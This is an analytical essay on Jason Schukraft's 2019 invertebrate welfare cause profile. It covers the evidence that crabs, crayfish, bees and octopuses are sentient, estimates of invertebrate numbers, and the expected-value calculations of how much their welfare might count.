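# Jason Schukraft's Invertebrate Welfare Cause Profile (2019)

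## What the profile proposes

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Its members divide the world's problems into broad cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. To decide where the next dollar should go, they apply three tests: how big the problem is (importance), how little anyone is doing about it (neglectedness), and how far extra work would help (tractability). A cause has to do reasonably well on all three, because a donation does little good if nobody can do anything about the problem, however big it is, or if other donors have already paid to solve it.

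In *Invertebrate Welfare Cause Profile*, Jason Schukraft (2019) applied these tests to invertebrates, animals without backbones such as insects, crabs and octopuses. He concluded that effective altruists should spend a larger share of their animal welfare budget on these animals, and that for now the money should go to research. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 9 July 2019.

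### Origins

Schukraft was then a junior research analyst at Rethink Priorities, a small research group that works mostly on animal welfare. Its December 2019 staff biographies say he had a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin and specialised in questions involving both epistemology and applied ethics. Peter Hurford and Marcus Davis founded the group in January 2018 and, in *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019*, described its purpose as finding research results that effective altruists could act on. The group chose the forum as its main outlet because it expected the movement's funders and charity directors to see its work there. This purpose and audience help to explain why such a philosophical essay ends with a recommendation about budget shares.

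The profile came at the end of the group's invertebrate sentience project. Daniela Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that the project ran from May 2018 to June 2019 and had four members: Waldhorn, Davis, Hurford and Schukraft. Waldhorn and Davis both warned readers that they were not experts on consciousness. The team mainly gathered and interpreted what biologists had already published. It picked 53 features that might indicate a capacity to feel, such as learning to avoid harm, and searched the literature for evidence of each in 18 groups of organisms, 12 of them invertebrate.

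Nine forum posts came before the profile. The first covered the philosophical difficulty of detecting pain and pleasure in other species, and the second covered the team's method. The next three explained the features the team chose, another three presented the findings, and the ninth discussed what we can learn about sentience from the things humans do unconsciously. Schukraft's profile was the tenth post and the first to address what to do about the results.

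### Terms

Schukraft uses "sentience", "phenomenal consciousness" and "subjective experience" interchangeably. An animal is sentient if there is something it is like to be that animal, however faint or strange. Valenced experience is the narrower category of experience that feels good or bad. Every animal with valenced experience is sentient, but the reverse need not hold. A creature that experienced only light and dark, and found neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would be sentient but unable to suffer.

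Welfare depends on valence, so if no invertebrate can feel good or bad, there is no invertebrate welfare to improve, even if some invertebrates are conscious. Schukraft accepts this and gives it as one reason the phrase "invertebrate welfare" is misleading. In his summary, he refers to evidence that some invertebrates are sentient, but his argument depends on the stronger claim that some can feel good or bad.

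He does not treat all invertebrates alike. Three groups serve as his case studies:

- coleoid cephalopods: octopuses, squid and cuttlefish
- decapod crustaceans: crabs, lobsters, crayfish, shrimps and prawns
- eusocial insects: ants, termites and many bees and wasps, which live in colonies where some members breed and the others work

The second and third groups are arthropods, the phylum that also includes spiders and all other insects. Schukraft finds little evidence that jellyfish, sponges, roundworms or earthworms are conscious. A jellyfish has a net of nerves but no central organ that combines their signals, and many researchers think combining signals is the function of consciousness.

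### The argument in outline

Schukraft arranges the essay by the three tests and does not number his premises. In steps, the argument is this:

1. Invertebrates are vastly numerous. They make up more than 99.9% of all animals.
2. Some of them, especially cephalopods and arthropods, may well have valenced experience.
3. If they do, their moral weight is not negligible: their pains and pleasures count for something substantial beside those of vertebrates.
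4. Almost nobody spends money on their welfare. Effective altruists give it less than 1% of what they spend on animals.
5. Research can reduce the uncertainty about which invertebrates can suffer and what would help them.
6. So invertebrates should get a larger share of animal spending.

The first three premises together make the case for importance using expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. By this measure, a 5% chance that a thousand animals are suffering counts as much as the certainty that fifty are. Premise 2 can therefore be quite weak, since the size of the population is supposed to compensate for a low probability of sentience. Schukraft aims only to show that invertebrate sentience is "somewhat plausible", which he takes to be compatible with a credence (a degree of belief) well below 50%.

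Large numbers cannot make up for doubts about premise 5 in the same way, because if no amount of study would tell anyone whether ants suffer, their number would be no reason to fund the study. The team had some experience relevant to this premise. A co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, who had supervised some of the work, wrote on the forum two and a half years later that he had initially doubted both that invertebrates were of moral concern and that there was any practical way to find out. He said the project had shifted his views on both. This insider's testimony is evidence that a literature review can change a reader's mind, but it doesn't show that the new opinion is closer to the truth.

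Schukraft describes the whole approach as comparative. Effective altruists who work on animals already spend heavily on mammals and birds, and somewhat less on fish. They believe these animals are sentient because of how the animals behave and how their nervous systems are built. Biologists have found the same kinds of evidence in some invertebrates, so anyone persuaded by it for a chicken or a trout should at least take it seriously for a crab. Schukraft grants that the evidence for arthropods is weaker, but there are so many more of them that the expected value of helping them might still be higher.

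This argument from consistency suits Schukraft's intended readers because he can hold them to a standard they already use without offering a theory of consciousness. It is therefore less persuasive to a reader who doubts that fish feel anything. Someone who cares about chickens could also resist it by basing their concern on the ancestry and much of the brain structure that birds share with mammals. That case would weaken steadily with evolutionary distance and might fail well before it reached insects. Schukraft's method puts more stress on behaviour. He later explained on the forum that he takes the sentience of mammals as given, asks what sentience does for them, and looks for animals that behave in analogous ways. How much this method can prove depends on the experiments.

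### What "supporting the cause" means

Schukraft writes that to support invertebrate welfare in 2019 means "supporting additional research on invertebrate sentience, advocacy strategies, and cost-effective interventions", which is much less than the phrase "cause area" suggests. Someone who opposes the cause would give that research a lower priority. A person can support it now and oppose it later, once the results come in. Four months later, in the next numbered post of the series, Waldhorn repeated that, for Rethink Priorities, support meant promoting research for the present.

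Schukraft also limits the comparison to how to divide a budget that donors have already set aside for animals. He does not argue that animals should get money that now goes to malaria nets. This fits the group's general practice. Davis explained in a 2019 talk that its researchers studied topics within each of the movement's camps and did not try to rank the camps.

The argument's conclusion, that we should learn more, is modest, but the argument still excludes some candidates. The team also checked how often its features turn up in plants and single-celled organisms, which hardly anyone believes to be conscious, and Waldhorn judged these organisms very probably not sentient. A proposal for research on plant welfare would therefore fail at premise 2.

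The problem is that Schukraft applies the tests of importance and tractability to different things. He measures importance by everything that the world's invertebrates might be suffering, but says that only the tractability of *research* matters, since supporting the cause at this stage means only supporting research. A study of pain in crayfish reduces suffering only if it changes what somebody does and what they do works, so its expected value is the size of the problem multiplied by the chance of each step. Schukraft estimates neither chance, and either might be very small.

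Schukraft argues that the field could absorb only a modest sum in the near term, so research into invertebrate welfare would be cheap and would need only a small chance of mattering to be worthwhile. For readers who feel sure that nothing could help invertebrates, he also describes several things people could do straight away, from using gentler insecticides to banning the boiling of live lobsters. These points show that the research is not pointless, but not that it is better than the alternatives. The natural comparison is with another small research grant, such as one on the welfare of farmed fish, where a useful finding might be easier to put into practice.

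Funders could drop the cause later, and Schukraft names three discoveries that would count against it: that consciousness is confined to vertebrates, that invertebrate experiences have negligible moral value, or that there is no cost-effective way to help. He sets no threshold for any of them, so a funder could not tell in advance when to stop. Waldhorn's follow-up gives no stopping point either, but it is more specific about what to look for. She argues that if most invertebrate responses to harm turned out to be rigid and pre-programmed, the animals would have much less need to learn from harm, and so less use for pain. More than two-fifths of the entries for invertebrates in the team's table were blank, so much remained to investigate.

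In one place Schukraft goes beyond his own definition, writing that the most important step at this stage is plausibly to raise awareness of the cause. That is mild advocacy, and it is harder to take back than a literature review. He warns in a note that a clumsy campaign could damage effective altruism as a whole and that a badly chosen first message could be hard to undo. If so, changing one's mind later is easy only as long as the money goes to research. Schukraft's employer, Rethink Priorities, does the kind of research he recommends, as he acknowledges when he offers its services for a survey of public attitudes. This is a reason to want the alternatives costed, though not an objection to the premises.

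### One cause or dozens?

The term "invertebrate" covers all animals without a backbone, including ones as different as squid and sponges, and Schukraft concedes that hardly anything is true of invertebrates in general. He calls the single label a simplification and thinks a mature field might contain dozens of unrelated projects. For example, a campaign for humane insecticides and a campaign for better treatment of octopuses in laboratories would need different scientists and would probably have to persuade different officials. In his view, the projects belong together because people have historically ignored the welfare of all these animals, and part of the work is to find out which of them matter and how much.

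This is a sensible enough reason to put the research under one heading, since the same team can search the literature on bees and on snails for the same list of features. In the argument, though, the grouping risks combining the numbers of one kind of animal with the evidence of sentience in another. Roundworms are extremely numerous but show few signs of sentience. Octopuses show the most signs, but nobody supposes that they make up much of the 99.9%. An argument that relied on roundworms for premise 1 and octopuses for premise 2 would not establish its conclusion for either animal.

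The argument is sound only if all its premises are true of some single group. Schukraft recognises this. He says that total numbers are irrelevant if only a handful of species are sentient, and his conclusion is about arthropods, which are very numerous and, in his judgement, among the better candidates for sentience. Even this group may be too broad, since it includes both lobsters and mites, and Waldhorn and colleagues advised against extending their findings beyond the groups they had studied. For octopuses, there is a different, more ordinary argument that rests on strong evidence and does not need enormous numbers.

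### The promised counterarguments

In the introduction, Schukraft says that a separate post, due the following month, will present and examine the best arguments against the analysis. In the section on sentience, he admits that the behaviour he describes has many possible explanations that do not involve consciousness, and he leaves discussion of them to the "forthcoming counterarguments post".

The essay does not seem to have come out as part of the series, though it could exist under an unrelated title or without a tag. The EA Forum's *Invertebrate Welfare* sequence contains eleven posts, beginning with the profile, and none of the titles fits. The numbering of the original series leaves no gap either. Waldhorn's post of 11 November 2019 is numbered eleventh, directly after the profile, and Rethink Priorities labelled another, published three days later, the fourteenth. The EA Forum's archive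 for that month shows two more invertebrate posts by the team between them, one on possible interventions and one on honey bees, which would account for the twelfth and thirteenth. Rethink Priorities' review of its work at the end of 2019 mentions the profile and its follow-ups, but no reply to the profile. The EA Forum's *Invertebrate welfare* topic page, which lists posts up to August 2026, also includes nothing by Schukraft that matches the description.

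Some of what it might have contained appeared elsewhere. In November 2019 the four team members published their separate opinions on whether to estimate the probability that various invertebrates are sentient. Davis and Hurford gave estimates. Schukraft declined because he thought any figures would be too fragile to act on and might do slight harm. His argument counts against giving numbers too early, but not against doing the research. A later forum comment by Schukraft comes nearer to an objection. He advises against relying too heavily on the number of invertebrates, since differences in how much each animal can feel might matter more. He adds that expected value may stop being a good guide when probabilities are small enough, though he is not sure how small. Otherwise bacteria, which far outnumber even roundworms, would take priority over everything else.

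## The evidence that some invertebrates are sentient

Schukraft takes his method from the philosopher Michael Tye's 2016 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*. Tye relies on inference to the best explanation, which means considering the hypotheses that could explain an animal's behavior and provisionally accepting the best one. People already reason this way about each other. In *A Useful Empirical Resource*, the second post of the series, Schukraft gives the example of someone who cuts a hand, cries out and bandages the wound. The person could be a robot programmed to act like this, but pain is the simpler explanation. Later evidence can overturn the inference, such as the discovery of a radio receiver where the person's brain should be. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. For an animal, a defeater might be a nervous system too small to support experience, or a failure to avoid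 things that injure it.

The best available explanation can still be probably false. Suppose nine hypotheses fit a behaviour, and the best deserves a credence of 20% while the other eight deserve 10% each. The best is then twice as likely as any other, but it is still 80% likely to be false. Schukraft can still achieve his modest aim, since his expected value calculation uses a credence as low as 1%. But that calculation needs a probability, and Tye's method only identifies the best explanation.

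How much a behaviour should raise the probability that an animal is sentient depends on how much more likely the behaviour is if the animal feels something than if it doesn't. If a crab in pain would certainly act in a given way, and a crab that felt nothing would do so half the time, seeing the behaviour should raise a 10% credence that the crab is in pain to only about 18%. So explanations that don't involve consciousness matter a great deal, even when they are not the most natural ones.

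### Four experiments

Nearly all invertebrates pull away from things that might harm them. This is weak evidence of pain, because nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, can trigger a withdrawal without the animal feeling anything. People in a coma may pull back a leg when a doctor pinches it, as Rethink Priorities pointed out in its follow-up to the profile. But a pure reflex should not depend on the animal's other needs. If a hungry animal tolerates a harmful stimulus that a well-fed one avoids, its nervous system is probably weighing one need against another.

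Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and often leave them after an electric shock. Barry Magee and Robert Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, gave crabs shocks of rising voltage in the presence of a predator's odour, some other odour or none. Crabs that could smell the predator were less likely to come out. A crab without its shell is easy prey, and the Rethink Priorities profile treats the result as a sign that the animals weigh pain against fear. That reading is less secure because a high concentration of the other odour also kept crabs in their shells, and because the odour made no difference to the voltage at which crabs left, among those that did. The shock might trigger leaving and the odour inhibit it without the crab feeling anything, though this would still be more than a reflex. Magee and Elwood say only that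 their results are consistent with pain.

The same two biologists had already tested whether shore crabs, which normally hide in the dark, can learn to avoid a shock. In *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning in the shore crab* (2013), they put each crab in a brightly lit chamber with two dark shelters, one of which delivered shocks, and repeated the trial ten times. Crabs that received a shock on the second trial were more likely to try the other shelter on the third. As the trials went on, a growing share of those in the shock shelter escaped into the light. Schukraft simplifies the design to a choice between one dark chamber and one lit one, and thinks a compelling explanation is that the crabs feel pain and learn from it. The alternative is simple learning, in which a shock makes the crab less likely to repeat whatever movement came before it. A final test fits this alternative quite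 well. When the experimenters changed the direction a crab faced at the start, it went to the shock shelter, so it had apparently learned which way to walk rather than which place to avoid.

Research on crayfish comes closer to showing emotion. In *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, Pascal Fossat and colleagues (2014) used a cross-shaped underwater maze with lit and dark arms. Unstressed crayfish preferred the dark but explored both. After shocks unrelated to light, crayfish stayed out of the lit arms, and an injection of chlordiazepoxide, a drug for human anxiety, ended the avoidance. This resembles anxiety in people, which also spreads to things unconnected with the original threat. However, injecting unstressed crayfish with serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the same avoidance. Crayfish and humans may have inherited a chemical mechanism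 that makes an animal cautious, whether or not the caution feels like anything. Evidence that stressed crayfish sought out the drug would be a stronger sign of sentience.

In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron (2013) trained bees to tell visual patterns apart, rewarding right answers with sugar and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. Bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the patterns were hard to distinguish, which improved their success rate, and they carried the habit over to a new task. Perhaps the bees knew that they were unsure. Perry and Barron also discuss a simpler explanation, that a bee learns to associate certain displays with quinine and leaves when the association is strong enough. Even if bees do monitor their own uncertainty, this bears more on whether they are conscious than on whether they have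 good and bad feelings, which Schukraft's argument requires.

These experiments rule out the simplest view of invertebrates, that each stimulus triggers one fixed response. It is much harder to say how strongly they favour feeling over flexible processing without feeling. Two of the four experiments come from the same laboratory, so independent replication would be very useful.

The profile's best candidates for sentience are octopuses, which have about 500 million neurons and a central brain that combines information from the senses. In 2005 a European Union scientific panel concluded that cephalopods' nervous systems were complex enough for pain, and the EU later gave cephalopods the same protection in research as vertebrates. Some of the more famous evidence is weaker than it looks. Octopuses carry coconut shells and shelter in them, but Waldhorn and colleagues note that, without controlled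 experiments, scientists cannot rule out simpler explanations than intelligent tool use.

### The Invertebrate Sentience Table

Schukraft chose these examples from the team's Invertebrate Sentience Table, which covers 53 features and has 636 entries for the 12 invertebrate groups alone. The features fall into eight categories: anatomy, reactions to harm, learning, cognitive sophistication, trade-offs between competing needs, signs of mood, responses to drugs, and navigation. Where the researchers found enough evidence to judge, they rated how likely the organism was to have the feature and linked the studies.

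The table was partly a response to a 2014 review by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, which compared 17 features across seven broad groups. Sneddon's team ticked a feature for a whole group if one species in it had that feature. Schukraft objected that a group could therefore get all 17 ticks even if no species in it had more than one of the features. His team used narrower groups, such as ants or a single genus of cockroaches. This makes the entries more informative about the animals studied, but less useful to a donor who wants to know about insects in general.

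Roughly 277 of the invertebrate entries (43.6%) were blank. These gaps matter especially because the most neglected indicator was trade-offs between competing needs, which count for more than reflexes as evidence of sentience. For most of the invertebrates, nobody knew whether they had nociceptors, the cells that detect harmful stimuli, or whether such cells connected to a central brain. Faunalytics' *Invertebrate Sentience* lists availability of data among the criteria for choosing the animals, along with likelihood of sentience, exploitation by humans and population size, so the gaps are presumably worse for the average invertebrate.

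Some of the filled entries were also weaker evidence than the team had expected. Schukraft had suggested that pain might exist because it leaves lasting memories, which would make learning from injury some of the best evidence of pain. But the team found reports of simple learning even in single-celled organisms and in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spinal cord. Davis concluded that simple learning is weak evidence of sentience, though one could instead conclude that sentience is everywhere. He largely disregarded simple learning when he formed his own view.

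His choice seems right, but simple learning still has some value as evidence. If a complete inability to learn would count against sentience, the ability to learn must count slightly in favour. Davis's discount most weakens the evidence from the shore crab experiment. The crayfish result depends much less on learning, and the bees' transfer of a strategy to a new task is less like anything reported in a spinal cord.

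### The dispute over numbers

None of this gives a probability of sentience. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published separate opinions in November 2019 as a compromise, because the team had split two to two over whether to give figures.

Hurford thought that researchers who had spent a year on the subject should give busy readers the clearest conclusion they could. Numbers also make it easier to see exactly where two people disagree. He put the probability that fruit flies are sentient at 30%, up from 10% before the project, and left sea hares, a kind of sea slug, at 5%. Moon jellyfish fell from 5% to below 3%. He reconstructed the earlier figures from memory because he had not written down his opinions at the time. His main reasons for doubt were that scientists might tend to publish startling results about clever animals, and that a future theory of consciousness might make behaviour matter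 less.

Davis gave figures mainly to make his reasoning transparent. His ranges were very wide, such as 2% to 50% for honey bees, and he thought his ranking of the animals was worth more than the numbers. He warned that putting his best guesses straight into a cost-effectiveness analysis would probably be "foolhardy". Waldhorn believed the field was too immature for informative figures, so she sorted the organisms into verbal categories, with criteria for each.

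Schukraft had three reasons for declining:

- Scores for narrow groups have little practical use. A real intervention would affect insects in general, not one genus of fruit fly, and a donor would also need to know how much an insect's welfare counts against a bird's.
- Readers would remember the numbers and forget the caveats.
- Biologists do not publish probabilities of sentience, so doing it might make a young organisation look unserious to the scientists whose help it needed.

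The first reason is the weakest, since a donor dividing a budget acts on some probability even if nobody writes it down. The second proved to be a good prediction. Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how Rethink Priorities later used the 2019 opinions as the starting point for a statistical model. Duffy gave equal weight to Davis's ranges, Hurford's figures and Waldhorn's verbal categories. She converted the categories into numerical probabilities, which Waldhorn had argued against using.

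The model then adjusts each starting probability by comparing the number of important indicators of sentience the animal appears to have with the number of them that can operate unconsciously in humans. If the two numbers are equal, the probability stays the same. To keep the adjustment small, Duffy raises the ratio of the numbers to the power of one quarter, so doubling the ratio multiplies the adjustment by only about 1.2. She calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary.

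| Animal | Waldhorn: is it conscious? | Davis: range | Duffy: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | Very probably yes | 50–90% | 88% |
| Octopuses | Very probably yes | 30–90% | 78% |
| Honey bees | Probably yes | 2–50% | 47% |
| Crayfish | Probably yes | 5–60% | 45% |
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5–50% | 45% |
| Crabs | Probably yes | 5–60% | 43% |
| Ants | Possibly yes | 2–50% | 30% |
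| Spiders | Possibly yes | 2–50% | 26% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | about 0.001–5% | 13% |
| Earthworms | Probably no | about 0.001–20% | 8% |
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | Probably no | about 0–1% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are not measurements. Honey bees started at 45% and finished at 47%, and crabs went from 43% to just under 43%, so the results for these animals are essentially the 2019 opinions again. The model also counts a blank in the table as the absence of a feature, which lowers the figures for animals that nobody has studied. Salmon come out at 45%, about the same as crayfish, but this similarity is not a discovery about fish, because the 2019 team had not assessed salmon and Duffy gave them the crabs' starting probability.

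The figures support Schukraft's modest claim, because people who had examined the literature and had serious doubts about it still gave several arthropods probabilities of sentience far above 1%. But readers who disagree with their starting assumptions will find little in the model to change their minds.

### Evidence since the profile

Later reviewers tried to make the judgements more systematic. In a 2021 report to the UK government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues set out eight criteria for sentience. Four concern the nervous system, including whether painkillers change its response to harm. The other four are behavioural: trading off harm against reward, tending wounds, complex learning, and seeking out painkillers when injured. In *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, Crump, Browning and colleagues describe the evidence for octopuses, crabs and lobsters as "convincing".

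In *Can Insects Feel Pain?* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. They found strong evidence of pain in adult flies and mosquitoes and in adult cockroaches and termites, which met six of the eight criteria. Bees, wasps and ants met fewer, and no insect clearly failed any. These conclusions are stronger than those Rethink Priorities reached in 2019, and the ranking is different, since Waldhorn had placed cockroaches below honey bees. Part of the difference may be that Gibbons and colleagues judged whole orders, so the evidence for different criteria could come from distantly related species. Schukraft had criticized the 2014 review for this.

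Researchers have also begun to fill some of the gaps in the evidence, including evidence that invertebrates make trade-offs, which was the scarcest kind in 2019. In a separate 2022 experiment, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some of them heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the feeders held equally sweet solutions, but used them more when they held a sweeter solution than the others. The bees relied on colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so the decision probably involved the brain and not just a reflex in the feet.

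This work has not answered the basic objection that an animal could in principle meet every behavioural criterion without feeling anything. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, call for better ways to separate conscious from unconscious emotion. Until researchers have them, each new experiment makes the "reflex" explanation less likely but does much less to rule out complex processing without experience.

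Farmed shrimp are a hard case because most are penaeids, and there is less evidence about penaeids than about crabs. In 2008 Stuart Barr, Elwood and colleagues dabbed acid on the antennae of glass prawns, which are not penaeids, and the animals groomed the treated spot. A local anaesthetic reduced the grooming. Two years later Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes tried acids and alkalis on a crayfish and two kinds of shrimp, one of them a penaeid, and found neither a behavioural reaction nor a response in the nerves of the antennae. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the species and chemicals differed, and an animal that ignores acid may still respond to heat or crushing. But little direct evidence supports the probabilities of sentience that people use for shrimp. Rethink Priorities had not studied shrimp in its sentience project, so Duffy used the starting figures for crabs.

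## How large the problem could be

The size of the problem depends on how many invertebrates there are, how likely they are to feel anything, and how much their feelings matter. Biologists can at least try to count the animals, but for most groups nobody has come close to a proper census.

### How many animals?

Schukraft puts the world's animals at around a sextillion (10²¹), of which 99.9998% are invertebrates. He takes both figures from a 2018 survey by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, who rounded their counts to the nearest power of ten. Brian Tomasik's *How many wild animals are there*, published on Reducing Suffering, reproduces their table, which lists a sextillion nematodes (roundworms), 100 quintillion (10²⁰) marine arthropods, 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) land arthropods and 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) fish.

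About nine-tenths of the total are therefore nematodes, which Schukraft considers poor candidates for consciousness. But his premise doesn't depend on them, because land arthropods alone outnumber fish by a thousand to one.

Schukraft's figure for insects, 1 to 10 quintillion, is much less reliable. It comes from a 1960 paper by the entomologist C. B. Williams, who started from soil samples at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in south-east England. As collecting techniques improved, counts there rose from 20 million insects an acre to between 200 and 400 million, or about 5 to 10 per square centimetre. Williams multiplied this by the Earth's land surface, got roughly 8 quintillion, and lowered the estimate because so much land is cold. He thought the true number was probably between 100 quadrillion and 10 quintillion, so the lower end of Schukraft's range is ten times that of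 Williams's.

Tomasik thinks Williams probably counted mites, which are not insects, and springtails, tiny soil animals that biologists no longer class as insects. Schukraft warns that the study is old and simplistic, and that the figure may describe all land arthropods. Others have used the figure because they had nothing better. BioNumbers, a Harvard database, lists it in the entry *Estimated number of insects on earth at a given moment* with the remark "Better ref needed".

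Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues published a better count in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), using about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They estimate that the soil holds 10 quintillion arthropods, give or take a factor of two, and that those living above ground add little to the number. This is at the top of Williams's range. But more than 95% of these soil arthropods are mites and springtails, so all the others, including insects, number at most about 500 quadrillion. There are probably fewer true insects than Schukraft's minimum.

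*Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) traces the first published estimate of the global ant population to a children's book that gave no calculation. It reviews a much better estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues, who scaled up from leaf litter samples to get 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million per person. Fayle and Klimes expect this figure to rise as researchers sample more soil and treetops. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate 50 quadrillion, not counting ants in trees. Schukraft calls ants by far the most numerous insects, but either estimate is at most 5% of his lowest total for all insects.

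He also cites figures of 800 trillion Antarctic krill, apparently excluding larvae, and 220 to 526 billion decapods killed in aquaculture in 2015. Even the lower decapod figure is almost three times the number of land vertebrates killed for food each year, and it excludes decapods that were caught in the wild or died before slaughter. There are far fewer farmed decapods than mites, but people control how the decapods live and die.

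### The calculation in the footnote

In note 22 of the profile, Schukraft works out what these numbers might be worth. He starts with 10 quintillion arthropods and supposes that there is only a 1% chance that their experiences matter morally. He then assumes that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, giving an average arthropod 100,000 and a rodent-like vertebrate 100 million:

10,000,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 × (100,000 ÷ 100,000,000) = 100,000,000,000,000

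So arthropods would be worth about 100 trillion rodent-like vertebrates, while there are probably no more than a trillion birds. If each bird counts as one of these vertebrates, arthropods would be worth as much as all birds even at a credence of 0.01%. Schukraft, who later declined to publish probabilities of sentience, uses the 1% only to show that the argument works even with a low credence.

Schukraft's average of 100,000 neurons, which he calls conservative, looks too high. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017), all the animals on Earth have between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, shared roughly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. Schukraft's inputs imply 10²⁴ in arthropods alone. If arthropods have a third of the blog's total, his 100 trillion falls to about 3 to 30 trillion.

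That is still more than the number of birds, but the comparison with fish is less clear. Schukraft writes that, at a more reasonable credence than 1%, arthropods would have a higher expected worth than any class of vertebrates. If fish and arthropods have about the same number of neurons, this is true only if arthropods are at least as likely as fish to be sentient, which few people believe. The much larger count of marine arthropods by Bar-On and his co-authors could still make Schukraft's claim true.

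Most of the 10 quintillion animals are mites and springtails, but the best evidence of sentience concerns crabs, crayfish and bees. Vasco Grilo's *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* (2025) gives figures for repeating the calculation with narrower groups: 250,000 neurons for a soil ant, 86,000 for a shrimp, and 230 billion farmed shrimp alive at any time.

| Animals | Number alive | Neurons each | Worth at 1% credence, in rodent-like vertebrates | Credence needed to match a trillion birds |
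|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arthropods (Schukraft's figures) | 10 quintillion | 100,000 | 100 trillion | 0.01% |
| Soil arthropods except mites and springtails | 500 quadrillion | 100,000 | 5 trillion | 0.2% |
| Ants | 20 quadrillion | 250,000 | 500 billion | 2% |
| Farmed shrimp | 230 billion | 86,000 | 2 million | No credence is enough |

The argument holds for ants, since the 2% they need is the bottom of the range Davis gave for them in 2019. It fails badly for farmed shrimp, because on this measure all of them together would be worth only about 200 million rodents even if they were certainly sentient. Putting farmed shrimp near the top of the list would require a different theory of moral weight.

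These totals estimate how much welfare, good or bad, might be at stake, not how much suffering there is. Schukraft concedes that most invertebrate lives may already be good, and that even if they are bad, there may be no affordable way to improve them. A faster-acting insecticide could spare insects some pain whether their lives are good or bad, but changing the number of insects could do good or harm depending on what their lives are like.

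### Is an insect's pain fainter?

Matt Ball, an animal advocate, has argued that even if insects have experiences, the most intense would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft replies that it is hard to see why such a faint feeling would evolve. Pain motivates animals to avoid injury and pleasure motivates them to mate, but a barely perceptible experience would be a weak motivator.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because an animal acts on whichever of its feelings is strongest at the time. A pain that would be trivial to a human could still motivate an insect if the insect's other feelings were even fainter. Motivation depends on differences in strength between an animal's own feelings, so it is weak evidence of how intense those feelings are compared with ours.

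Schukraft also considers whether invertebrates might be less conscious than vertebrates. By his definition consciousness is all or nothing, but an animal can be conscious for more or less of the day, through more or fewer senses, and in more or less detail. He thinks arthropods, which combine information from several senses, needn't be much less conscious than the average vertebrate in these respects. But he doesn't think counting the senses is enough, and remarked in reply to a comment that Helen Keller's experiences were not worth less than his own.

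Next he speculates that simpler minds may need stronger pain. Severe pain is distracting, so evolution should make pain no stronger than an animal needs to learn what to avoid. A less clever animal may need a stronger signal than a clever one to learn the same lesson. If so, humans might feel the least intense pain of any animal. Schukraft calls this highly speculative and says he offers it only to push back against the opposite intuition. He credits Gavin Taylor with the alternative that intelligence might help an animal spot how regular a pattern is, which wouldn't affect how much each instance has to hurt. Evolution could also give a simple animal a fixed escape response, so that it wouldn't need to learn one.

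How long an experience feels could also matter. Small animals with fast metabolisms tend to process information faster on some measures, so a minute of pain might feel longer to a honey bee than to a person. A commenter on the profile warned against reading too much into this. Flying insects are unstable in the air and have to correct themselves within a few wingbeats, but a bumblebee can take more than ten seconds to tell two flowers apart. The speed of a bee's flight reflexes may therefore have little to do with the speed of any experience it has. The commenter still expected smaller animals to have somewhat faster experience, which seems fair.

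Finally, some philosophers think that moral status increases with mental and social complexity. Schukraft quotes the ethicist David DeGrazia, who defends such a sliding scale. Schukraft argues that bees, wasps and ants do surprisingly well on it. Honey bees were better than rats and pigeons at waiting for a larger, later reward. Wasps can infer an order they have not seen, and ants kept alone die sooner. Honey bees also have 59 distinct types of behaviour, compared with 22 for the moose, 44 for the De Brazza monkey and 123 for the bottlenose dolphin. Schukraft says the bee compares favourably with these animals, but the dolphin's count is more than twice the bee's. Such counts also depend on how finely observers divide up what an animal does.

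This argument is in tension with the one about simple minds. If cleverness makes pain milder, the evidence that bees are clever is also evidence that their pain is mild. Someone who accepts both arguments would have to say how far one offsets the other. Schukraft cautiously concludes that insects may well matter less than mammals, but that the case for invertebrates in general mattering *far* less is weak. Most of his arguments only cast doubt on other people's reasons for a low figure, without establishing an alternative figure.

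### Welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities later tried to estimate the welfare ranges of different animals, in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst an animal can feel, usually expressed as a percentage of the human range. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Fischer compared individuals to buckets and welfare to water, and said that some kinds of animal may be large buckets and others tiny ones.

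The team looked for traits that might go with a wider range of feeling, scored each species on them, and combined the results of several models. Its 2023 estimates, which allow for the chance that an animal feels nothing, were about 21% for octopuses, 7% for honey bees, 4% for crayfish, 3% for shrimp, 2% for crabs and 0.2% for silkworms, compared with 33% for chickens. The estimate for shrimp in Fischer's later book is 8%.

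These figures are far higher than neuron counts would suggest. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so the book's estimate of 8% is about 86,000 times what the method in Schukraft's footnote would give. The world's farmed shrimp have the same capacity for welfare as about 200,000 people by neuron count, but as 18 billion people by the book's estimate, which is more than twice the human population. Disputes about how many animals there are make far less difference.

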